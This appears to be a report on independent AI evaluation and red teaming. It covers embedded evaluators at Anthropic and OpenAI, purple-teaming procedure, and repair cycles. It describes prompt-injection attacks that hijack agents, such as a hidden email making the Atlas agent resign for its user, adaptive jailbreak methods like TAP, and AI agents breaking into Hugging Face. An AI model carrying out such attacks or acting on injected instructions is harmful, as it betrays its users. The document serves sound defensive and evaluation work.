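Embedded evaluation began with short visits. METR records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and published the results in March 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, a total of six days to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, except where they noted it.

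A separate pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Reuters reports that someone accompanied the researchers on site and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". They found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

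The pilot is good evidence that two outsiders can learn a great deal in three weeks if they can read the code. Its terms were weakest on repairs. A company that spends money or staff time on an inspection should also let the inspectors return to test whether the faults have been fixed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's planned tasks include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, according to Reuters. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over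 five years.

A month later, Anthropic announced that it was also giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

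Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
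3. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

NPR had reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access too. But by mid-October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It is therefore hard to tell from the word "embedded" alone what an evaluator can see or say.

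### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

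- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about scope.
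- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help to correct faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

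Under Apollo's contract, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

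Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the published terms support much of the criticism. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, since the assessors cannot see the company's internal chat and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that norms for such assessments are not yet settled, that its protocols balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the agreements are a first phase. Calling them a first phase is a fair defence of short pilots, but a weaker defence of letting the company choose the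 interviewees, because assessors most need to find employees who have something awkward to report.

### Who pays, and what else they buy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Some of that power comes from money. Managers at the Chinese testing firms may have urged their red teams to go easy because they wanted another contract. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Under that policy, assessors can't be paid for a good report, but they may still hope that one will bring them more work.

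Some evaluators refuse payment from AI companies. METR relies on donors instead, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it wrote in one report that its access to unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to charge the companies it tests, but it still depends on their permission to see their next models.

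Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links of money and personnel between the AI industry and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), covers gaps in the AEF-1 standard. He argues that its check on evaluators' employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. Ties to the industry are grounds for suspicion but don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and METR and Redwood did report serious faults at OpenAI. People who understand these models well enough to test them have also often worked for the companies that build them. A waiting period between jobs would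 be a sensible compromise, as would requiring evaluators to disclose any job offer they receive during an assessment.

An evaluator's other business with the company is easier to prohibit. Six days after Amodei's promise, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It says AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to have several evaluators, who are free to report where they disagree.

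Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading other companies to adopt the product that its subsidiary is to test. NPR found that the press releases on the evaluation did not address this conflict. Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on one partner, and that Faculty's specialists have their own reputation to protect. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A firm with a joint sales business would struggle to show that it has no such dependence.

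Goodfire's independence is also open to doubt. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks its assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI. This work may make models safer, but Goodfire will be helping to correct the training it examines. If red teamers should have no part in building what they attack, Goodfire is closer to a blue team than to an independent assessor.

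### Secrets and dismissals

The companies have a serious reason to limit access, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models may visit a rival the following month. Before Anthropic settled its terms with METR, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. However, commercially valuable information can also be relevant to a model's risks. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

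Anthropic guards against leaks by keeping the embedded METR team's work separate from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for competitors too, but says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. OpenAI requires devices to stay on the premises so that files can't easily be copied. These precautions don't require a company to control what evaluators conclude, so fear of leaks justifies restricted access and a short list of redactions much better than it justifies a veto.

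The same tension arose in a dispute between OpenAI and former employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed three people for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. At the time, it was finalising the contracts it signed in November.

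The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a written policy by sending an evaluator a document that the evaluator needs. The public evidence does not show whether that happened here. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking, which would weaken an assessment that relies on interviews. A company can reduce this risk by stating in advance what staff may share. Anthropic encourages its employees to treat METR's team as they would a colleague working on the same risks. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would ease the fear of retaliation but would not resolve disagreement over what counts as a secret.

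### Laws, codes and the White House accord

These terms come almost entirely from private negotiation. After a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation. At the meeting, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI counts its November agreements towards this promise, although they give the four assessors very different amounts of time and access.

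The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. There are exceptions, for instance if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if a timely search fails to find a suitable evaluator. The code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose a common classification of access. Without one, a company could offer evaluators four days with a finished model and claim to have followed the code.

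California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits of AI developers. State bills can change a lot in the legislature, so a company should check the current text and status of both before planning around them.

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to say how extensive they must be. A legal duty would give evaluators more leverage, because a company could no longer respond to a demand for more time by cancelling the test. A good rule about what evaluators should measure would be harder to write. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that it is difficult to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. A law could leave the methods open but still set a minimum testing period, give evaluators the right to publish, and ban them from doing other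 business with the company. It could also stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators, as they do under the White House accord. Bank supervisors can already reject unsuitable testers.

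## How does a purple team turn attacks into lasting fixes?

The company has to repair a weakness whether an employee or an outside evaluator finds it. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes the weaknesses and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders do this work together.

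### Two reports and a replay

The most detailed public description of the process is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025). The ECB wrote it for attacks on financial firms' networks, so it is more useful to the people who monitor an AI system than to the people who train it.

A TIBER-EU test begins with preparation and research into the firm's likely attackers. The red team then attacks for at least twelve weeks without the blue team's knowledge. When the attacks end, the leader of the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team reports what it did, and the blue team reports what it noticed and how it responded. After exchanging reports, the two teams replay the attack together, reviewing the moves of both sides. They also hold a purple exercise on topics they choose jointly. The European Commission requires firms to complete both within ten weeks of the end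 of the attack. The ECB recommends holding the exercise after the replay and close to the delivery of the reports, while people still remember the details.

A replay depends on good records. At Google, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the red team must log everything that happens during an exercise. The log helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack, and the two teams use it afterwards to review what the blue team detected and missed.

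The purple exercise can cover missed detections, steps that nobody tried, and planned repairs. For missed detections, the ECB suggests that the red team repeat the attack on the live systems one step at a time while the blue team reports what it sees. The defence may have failed at a given step in one of five ways:

- The attack left no trace in the blue team's logs.
- The logs recorded it, but nobody recognised it as an attack.
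- It set off an alert that analysts misjudged, as when the retailer's analyst closed the refund alert as a false alarm.
- The defenders responded, but ineffectively.
- The response closed the attackers' route, but they reached their goal anyway.

The teams need to know which of these happened before they plan a fix, because better logging won't help an analyst who saw the alert and misread it.

The red team may have skipped some steps because it ran out of time or thought them too risky to try while the defenders were unaware. Afterwards, the two teams can try these steps together on the live systems or talk them through. A discussion can include senior managers who don't read logs, and it can cover more than the attack, such as how the firm would resume business after criminals had encrypted its data. The blue team can also describe its planned repairs to the red team, which is well placed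 to say how it would get around them.

The ECB warns that a blue team may struggle to switch from defending to cooperating right after the attack. It wants the red team to set an example by explaining its tactics thoroughly and acknowledging what the defence did well.

Afterwards the firm draws up a repair plan. For each finding, the European Commission requires the plan to include a root cause analysis, a proposed repair with its priority and expected completion, and the staff or department responsible. The plan must also give the risk of not fixing the weakness and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself. The firm must submit the plan within eight weeks after the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete.

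An AI developer can follow these steps in the same order but should move faster. It may replace the tested model before ten weeks are up, and a fault that lets fraudsters take money needs at least a temporary repair the same day. The teams can then use the replay to examine why the fault existed and why nobody noticed the attack.

### Catch-and-release

Sometimes the two sides have to cooperate before the attack is over. Suppose the red team has almost reached its goal, but the blue team keeps detecting it and blocking its accounts. The red team could try a different route early in a test, but near the end there may be no time for that, and the exercise would stop without anyone learning whether the last steps would have worked.

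"Catch-and-release" lets the test continue after the blue team detects an attack. The blue team learns that a test is under way, but not necessarily what kind or which scenarios it covers. It shares a dedicated channel with the control team and the red team. When the blue team detects something suspicious within agreed boundaries, it reports it there, and the red team says whether it is responsible. If it is, the blue team releases the account or machine it had blocked, and the attack continues. The teams agree beforehand which machines this covers and which responses the blue team may not skip.

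At the retailer, an analyst might freeze the account that sent the kettle email and ask the red team whether the account is theirs. If they say yes, the analyst unfreezes it, and the red team can try to make the agent reveal other customers' addresses. If they say no, the retailer has a real fraudster, and the analyst handles the case as usual.

The ECB treats catch-and-release as a last resort that needs approval from the authority's test managers. The reasons for revealing a test early mostly concern safety and secrecy. Revealing it makes the test less realistic, because defenders who know about a test look harder. The retailer should therefore count the analyst's first catch towards the detection rate and report any later ones separately. The ECB also describes a common mistake, in which the red team pauses after a detection and then resumes with the method the defenders have already caught.

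Two other methods can keep a test useful when it can't continue as planned. If the defenders discover the test very early, the teams can switch to a war game, in which the defenders also know what the attackers are trying to reach. If a real attempt might damage something important, both teams can demonstrate one weakness safely in a collaborative proof of concept, perhaps with dummy data on a test system.

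### From one email to a stored test

These methods show a company what its defenders missed. Fixing a weakness in a language model takes more steps, because the model's answers vary and a fix may work only against the attack that prompted it. The table shows one sensible way to divide the work.

| Step | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record the attack | Red team | The exact input, the version of the system and what it did |
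| Rerun it | Red team | A success rate, with the number of attempts |
| Group it with similar attacks | Purple team | A named weakness and the attacks that exploit it |
| Choose the repair | Builders, or watchers for a monitoring rule | A planned change, a responsible person and a date |
| Test held-out variants | Red teamers who had no part in the repair | A success rate on attacks the builders have not seen |
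| Check harmless requests | Product group, with the purple team | The share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly refuses |
| Add a regression test | Purple team keeps it; builders run it | A stored attack to repeat after every change |

A record of the kettle email should include its text, the model version, the developer's standing instructions, the tools available, the earlier messages in the conversation and the setting that controls randomness. If any of these has changed, the builders can't tell whether their repair stopped the attack or something else did.

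The red team should rerun each attack both before and after the repair. Some attacks succeed only by luck, and if one of these fails a few times after the repair, the builders may credit a change that did nothing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times when testing for gender bias.

The possible fixes for the kettle email are more training, a better filter, the original-card rule and an alert on refunds to new accounts. A combination is often best. For example, Microsoft's red team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service let attackers reach internal systems. The service's developers updated the component to remove the known fault and cut it off from the network to limit the damage from any future one.

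Any of these repairs can get in the way of honest customers. Some will truthfully write that a supervisor promised them a refund, and others will have closed the card they paid with. The retailer needs a collection of such emails to test the repairs, and someone responsible for customer service should help decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

The last step protects the repair against later changes, including changes to the model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that newer versions of Google's Gemini were not automatically better at resisting attacks. Some were easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's. A regression test shows whether an old attack works again, but passing it is weak evidence that the system can resist new ones.

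### Sixty attacks on the refund agent

The numbers in this example are invented. The retailer's red team has 60 emails that get unauthorised refunds from the agent. The team counts an email as working if it gets at least one refund in 50 attempts. It randomly picks 40 emails to share with the builders and holds out the other 20. The builders retrain the model and adjust the filter, then the red team sends all 60 emails again, 50 times each.

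| Emails | Number | Still work after the repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the builders | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Held out | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 60 | 11 | 18% |

A manager who saw only the results for the shared emails would think that the repair stopped 95% of attacks. Pooling all 60 emails gives 82%, which is also misleading. The held-out emails are the best guide to what a fraudster could do next, because the builders haven't seen the fraudster's next email either.

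A repair that removed the underlying weakness should have worked about equally well on both groups, since only chance decided which emails the builders saw. At the same 5% rate, one of the 20 held-out emails would still work, but nine do. If the repair were equally good against both groups, a random split would put nine or more of the eleven surviving emails in the held-out group only about once in 2,500 times. The repair therefore works better against the examples the builders saw than against the weakness itself. Perhaps the new filter catches "a supervisor has approved this" but not "head office has authorised this", or the same claim in French.

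The repair still did some good, since all 20 held-out emails worked before it and 11 no longer do. The 45% is imprecise because it comes from so few emails, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%. The interval for the shared emails ends at about 17%, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

Splitting the collection at random can hide this gap if it contains near-copies. If the builders receive one of two emails that differ by a single word, the other is hardly new to them. The red team should put near-copies in the same group and share or hold out each group as a whole. It then needs a larger collection, because ten versions of one email count as little more than one test.

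If the red team now hands over the nine surviving emails, the builders will probably stop those nine, but the retailer still won't know whether the agent would resist a tenth. The red team can instead tell the builders in general terms that the agent still acts on claims of authority when the wording changes. The builders could also enforce the original-card rule, which should hold however an email is worded.

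### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used an early version of this process for Phi-3, a family of small language models released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle. The developers collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them and measured the results. They gave promising versions to Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently, and used its findings to choose what to train on next. They repeated this cycle several times.

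The share of harmful answers to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. This figure has the same limitation as the 5% for the retailer's shared emails, because the red team's findings had shaped the training. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives no separate figure for red-team prompts that hadn't influenced the training, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement would extend to new attacks.

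The developers checked for wrong refusals using a public test with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. An older model, Phi-2, refused almost none of either kind. Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too, but how many more varies. Phi-3-medium and a version of Meta's Llama 3 each refused about 80% of the harmful prompts, but Phi-3-medium refused 12.4% of the harmless ones and the Llama model refused 2.4%.

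The cycle continued with Phi-3.5, which Microsoft announced in August 2024. The red team tested its larger version in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model resisted common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. But in all four languages, a role-play spread over several messages still led it to produce violent content, fake news and hate speech. Early in 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* concluded that the work of securing AI systems would never be complete. It recommended repeated break-fix cycles to make attacks more expensive, and purple teaming because repairs can create new risks.

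### Google tests new attacks as well as old ones

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further than Microsoft by publishing results for both old and new attacks. They gave Gemini access to simulated tools, such as email and a calendar, and put private information, such as a passport number, into an invented conversation. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event that contained hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if Gemini used one of its tools to send the private information to the attacker.

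To prepare Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks on the model and trained it on a safe response to each, in which it did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. The training included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar, and it used different conversations and private details from the tests. The smaller Flash version of the trained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, so the training did not noticeably reduce its general usefulness.

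The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were not used in the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

They then let automated attackers develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, called adaptive attacks because they adjust to the defence. In the most successful method, TAP, one language model writes variants of an attack, tries them on the target and keeps the promising ones. The best TAP attack succeeded 53.6% of the time through the email tool and 94.6% through the calendar, compared with 99.8% and 100% against Gemini 2.0. Two other methods did worse, and one, which adds random text to the attack, failed completely through the calendar.

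The 18% covers a large mixed set of old attacks, while the 94.6% is for the best new attack on one tool, so the two figures are not directly comparable. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because the same two measures were close together for Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues conclude that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

The 1,799 prompts used tools that were not in the training, but they still gave too favourable a result because the attacks were old. The retailer's 45% could be too low for the same reason. The red team wrote its held-out emails against the unrepaired agent, and a fraudster can keep trying emails until one gets past the repaired agent. A thorough test therefore includes both held-out emails and new attacks written against the repaired agent.

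As a second layer of defence, Shi and colleagues added a short warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The best TAP attack through the calendar succeeded against Gemini 2.0 10.8% of the time with the warning alone, and against Gemini 2.5 6.2% of the time with both the warning and the training. In this test, the warning helped a great deal, and more than the training did. But it could also stop users from sharing their details with someone they trust, and the researchers suspect that it suits their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. They also used the same attack methods for training and testing, so resistance to other methods remains unknown.

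### One business day, and one summer

Google's researchers worked inside the company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repairs that followed attacks by the two government institutes.

In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and browse the web for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the text it reads, and the full chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

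OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report, but it does not explain the repair or mention a retest. A chain like this is easier to break than a general weakness in a model is to fix, because closing one ordinary software hole may be enough. The quick fix is good evidence that the reporting channel worked, but it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could make its agent resist hijacking in general.

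The work with the UK institute took longer, from May until GPT-5's release in August. The institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans for the testers.

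The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. One group of faults let harmful material enter or leave the product without passing through moderation. OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration, because retraining a classifier would not have helped.

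OpenAI also improved its monitoring with a set of "universal" jailbreaks that the institute had found, and measured the improvement against the same set. The institute's continued search for new jailbreaks provides better evidence than that measurement, which has the same weakness as the retailer's 5%. According to OpenAI, finding a jailbreak that got past the whole system eventually required sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the repairs, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

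Other weaknesses need more than a quick repair. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the institutes' work with Anthropic uncovered a universal jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirm the collaborations but refer readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Most public information about the repairs therefore comes from the companies themselves.

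### An automated attacker for a browser agent

Software can work faster than weekly meetings allow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack it. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

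In one attack the attacker found, a malicious email tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while working on the request and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

When OpenAI finds a new class of successful attacks, it retrains the agent against its best automated attackers, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It also studies how each attack unfolded so it can improve the monitoring, the instructions given to the model and the safeguards around it. In December 2025, OpenAI released an agent retrained this way to all Atlas users. The company can also add techniques from real attacks to this process.

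OpenAI doesn't report success rates before or after the repair, or how often the new agent wrongly refuses requests, so readers can't tell how well it resists anyone other than the attacker it trained against. That attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning, but it may also develop habits that human fraudsters don't share. Google's results for new attacks suggest that a company should test a loop like this with methods developed outside it.

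### What sharing uses up

In all these cases, sharing attacks made repairs possible or faster. But once the builders have studied an attack, it can no longer be used to test how the system copes with something new. Close cooperation can also narrow the attackers' thinking. After enough replays, they know which defences the builders consider important and may concentrate on those, a "trap" that one researcher described to Ren and colleagues. The evidence for this second danger is weaker. The UK institute had inside knowledge and met OpenAI's staff every week, yet it kept finding faults. But nobody gave the same task to a second team without that knowledge, so there is no way to know what the institute overlooked.

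One remedy is for the red team to finish its attack before it hears the defenders' views, as in the secret phase of a TIBER-EU test. The ECB also involves the outside threat intelligence provider in the purple exercise, where the provider can suggest scenarios that neither team has thought of. Working apart delays fixes, because weaknesses stay open while the red team keeps them to itself.

Holding out some of the attacks has a similar drawback. The builders have fewer examples to learn from, and the company knowingly withholds details of some successful attacks from the people who could stop them. Sharing general findings, like those from Google's assurance evaluations, helps but may leave the builders guessing, and it too gradually makes the held-out set less useful as a test.

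The red team therefore has to keep replacing its tests. Once the builders have seen an attack, it can move to the regression collection, and a new one takes its place. Software can produce some attacks cheaply. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 computing a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Attacks that depend on human imagination cost much more, and so do expert judgements about whether an answer on a subject such as chemistry is dangerous.

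A company can also rotate its attackers so that some of the people testing a fix did not take part in the replay. But newcomers need time to learn the system, and each one is another person who knows its weaknesses. A small team will also have to pay for an outside tester occasionally.

Watchers need a similar precaution, because after a replay they may write an alert that recognises the red team's favourite phrase or the account it used in the exercise. Such an alert will perform very well in the next exercise if the red team uses the same tools, but it may miss a real fraudster. A rule that flags any refund to a new account is harder to evade, although it produces more false alarms for analysts to check.

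How much to hold out should depend on the harm an attack could do. The retailer can hold out an email that wins a £10 voucher. If an email empties customers' accounts, the red team should tell the builders and the watchers immediately and write a new held-out test to replace it.

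## How often should red-team exercises run?

A red team that keeps replacing its tests also has to decide when to run them. It can attack in sprints on fixed dates, such as once a quarter. It can wait for a change, such as a new model, tool or permission. Or it can use software to attack the system continuously. These schedules find different weaknesses, and a company can combine them, but they draw on the same people.

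### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous attacks

| Schedule | What it finds | What it misses | Staff | Effect on developers' plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sprints | Weaknesses that take skilled people days to work out, including combinations of small faults | Anything that appears after a sprint, until the next one | A skilled team for several weeks each quarter | Developers know the dates and can set aside time for repairs |
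| Tests triggered by a change | Faults that arrive with a new model, tool or permission | New attack techniques that work on an unchanged system, and changes that nobody reports | Testers on call, with an uneven workload | A test can hold up the change that triggered it |
| Continuous automated attacks | Old weaknesses that return, and rare failures that need many attempts | Attacks outside the software's range | Few attackers, but engineers to maintain the software and people to check its results | A steady flow of repairs with no natural pause |

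Suppose the retailer's red team finishes a sprint in January, and in February the product group lets the refund agent change delivery addresses. A fraudster may now be able to redirect somebody else's parcel with an email. If the red team tests only on a fixed schedule, it won't examine the new permission until April, but if new permissions also trigger an exercise, it would attack this one before customers could use it.

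Tests triggered by changes depend on people reporting those changes. A product manager who wants to launch may call the new permission a minor change, so the retailer should decide in advance which changes require a test. It can also build the rule into its release software, so that nobody can add a permission until the red team has recorded a result. If the retailer rents its model from an AI developer, the model may change without the retailer's engineers doing anything, so the supplier's updates should also require a test.

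Some weaknesses appear without any change to the system. For example, a researcher might publish a new way to hide instructions in a photograph, which would make the agent easier to attack. Most automated testing tools would miss this until somebody added the technique, although a trained automated attacker like the one OpenAI built for its browser agent might discover it. A sprint gives skilled people time to try the new technique and to look for faults that do little harm separately, like those in the filter, the payment software and the alert that all failed in the kettle email example.

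### Thirteen weeks at the retailer

A quarterly sprint could follow this plan:

| Weeks | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoping | The builders list what has changed since the last sprint. The red team chooses a target and an attacker to imitate, and agrees the rules of engagement |
| 2–3 | Attack | The red team attacks a recorded version of the agent, logs every attempt and estimates success rates |
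| 4 | Joint review | Both teams compare records and replay the attacks. Each finding gets a cause, an owner and a date |
| 5–7 | Repair | The builders change the agent, the filters or the payment software, and the watchers adjust their alerts |
| 8 | Retest | Red teamers try held-out and new attacks, and the product group checks harmless requests |
| 9–13 | Reserve | The builders redo repairs that failed. The red team tests new permissions and prepares new attacks |

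The first four weeks contain 20 business days. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider at least that long appropriate for most systemic-risk evaluations, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse them. They had the most capable models in mind, so a retailer might manage with less time. A TIBER-EU test would not fit into this plan because its attack phase alone lasts at least twelve weeks.

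If a four-person red team works full-time on the sprint in weeks 1 to 4 and week 8, the sprint takes 20 of the team's 52 person-weeks. The other 32 are available for triggered tests, new attacks, training and holidays. The reserve weeks also stop one failed retest from delaying the next sprint. Serious findings still go to the builders immediately.

Fixed dates make it easy to reserve engineers for weeks 5 to 7, but they also let a product group avoid scrutiny. The group can hold back a risky feature until the attack ends, then launch it in week 4 and have more than two months before the next sprint. The retailer can prevent this by making the launch itself trigger an exercise. An unannounced exercise at a random date would also make scrutiny harder to avoid.

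### How long a flaw goes unnoticed

A short calculation helps to compare a thorough test that runs rarely with a weaker one that runs often. Let *T* be the number of days between tests, and *p* the chance that any one test finds a given flaw. If the flaw appears at a random time, the next test is on average *T*/2 days away. On average it takes 1/*p* tests to find the flaw, so 1/*p* − 1 tests fail first, and each failure adds *T* days. The average wait is therefore:

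*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The values of *p* in the next table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Schedule | *T* | *p* | Average wait | Chance that the flaw remains unfound after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly expert tests | 91 days | 0.5 | About 137 days | 6% |
| Weekly automated tests | 7 days | 0.1 | About 67 days | 0.4% |
| Both, if they succeed or fail independently | | | About 46 days | 0.03% |

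On average, the weekly software finds the flaw in half the time the quarterly experts take, even though each run has only a 10% chance of finding it. If that chance were 5%, the software and the experts would take equally long.

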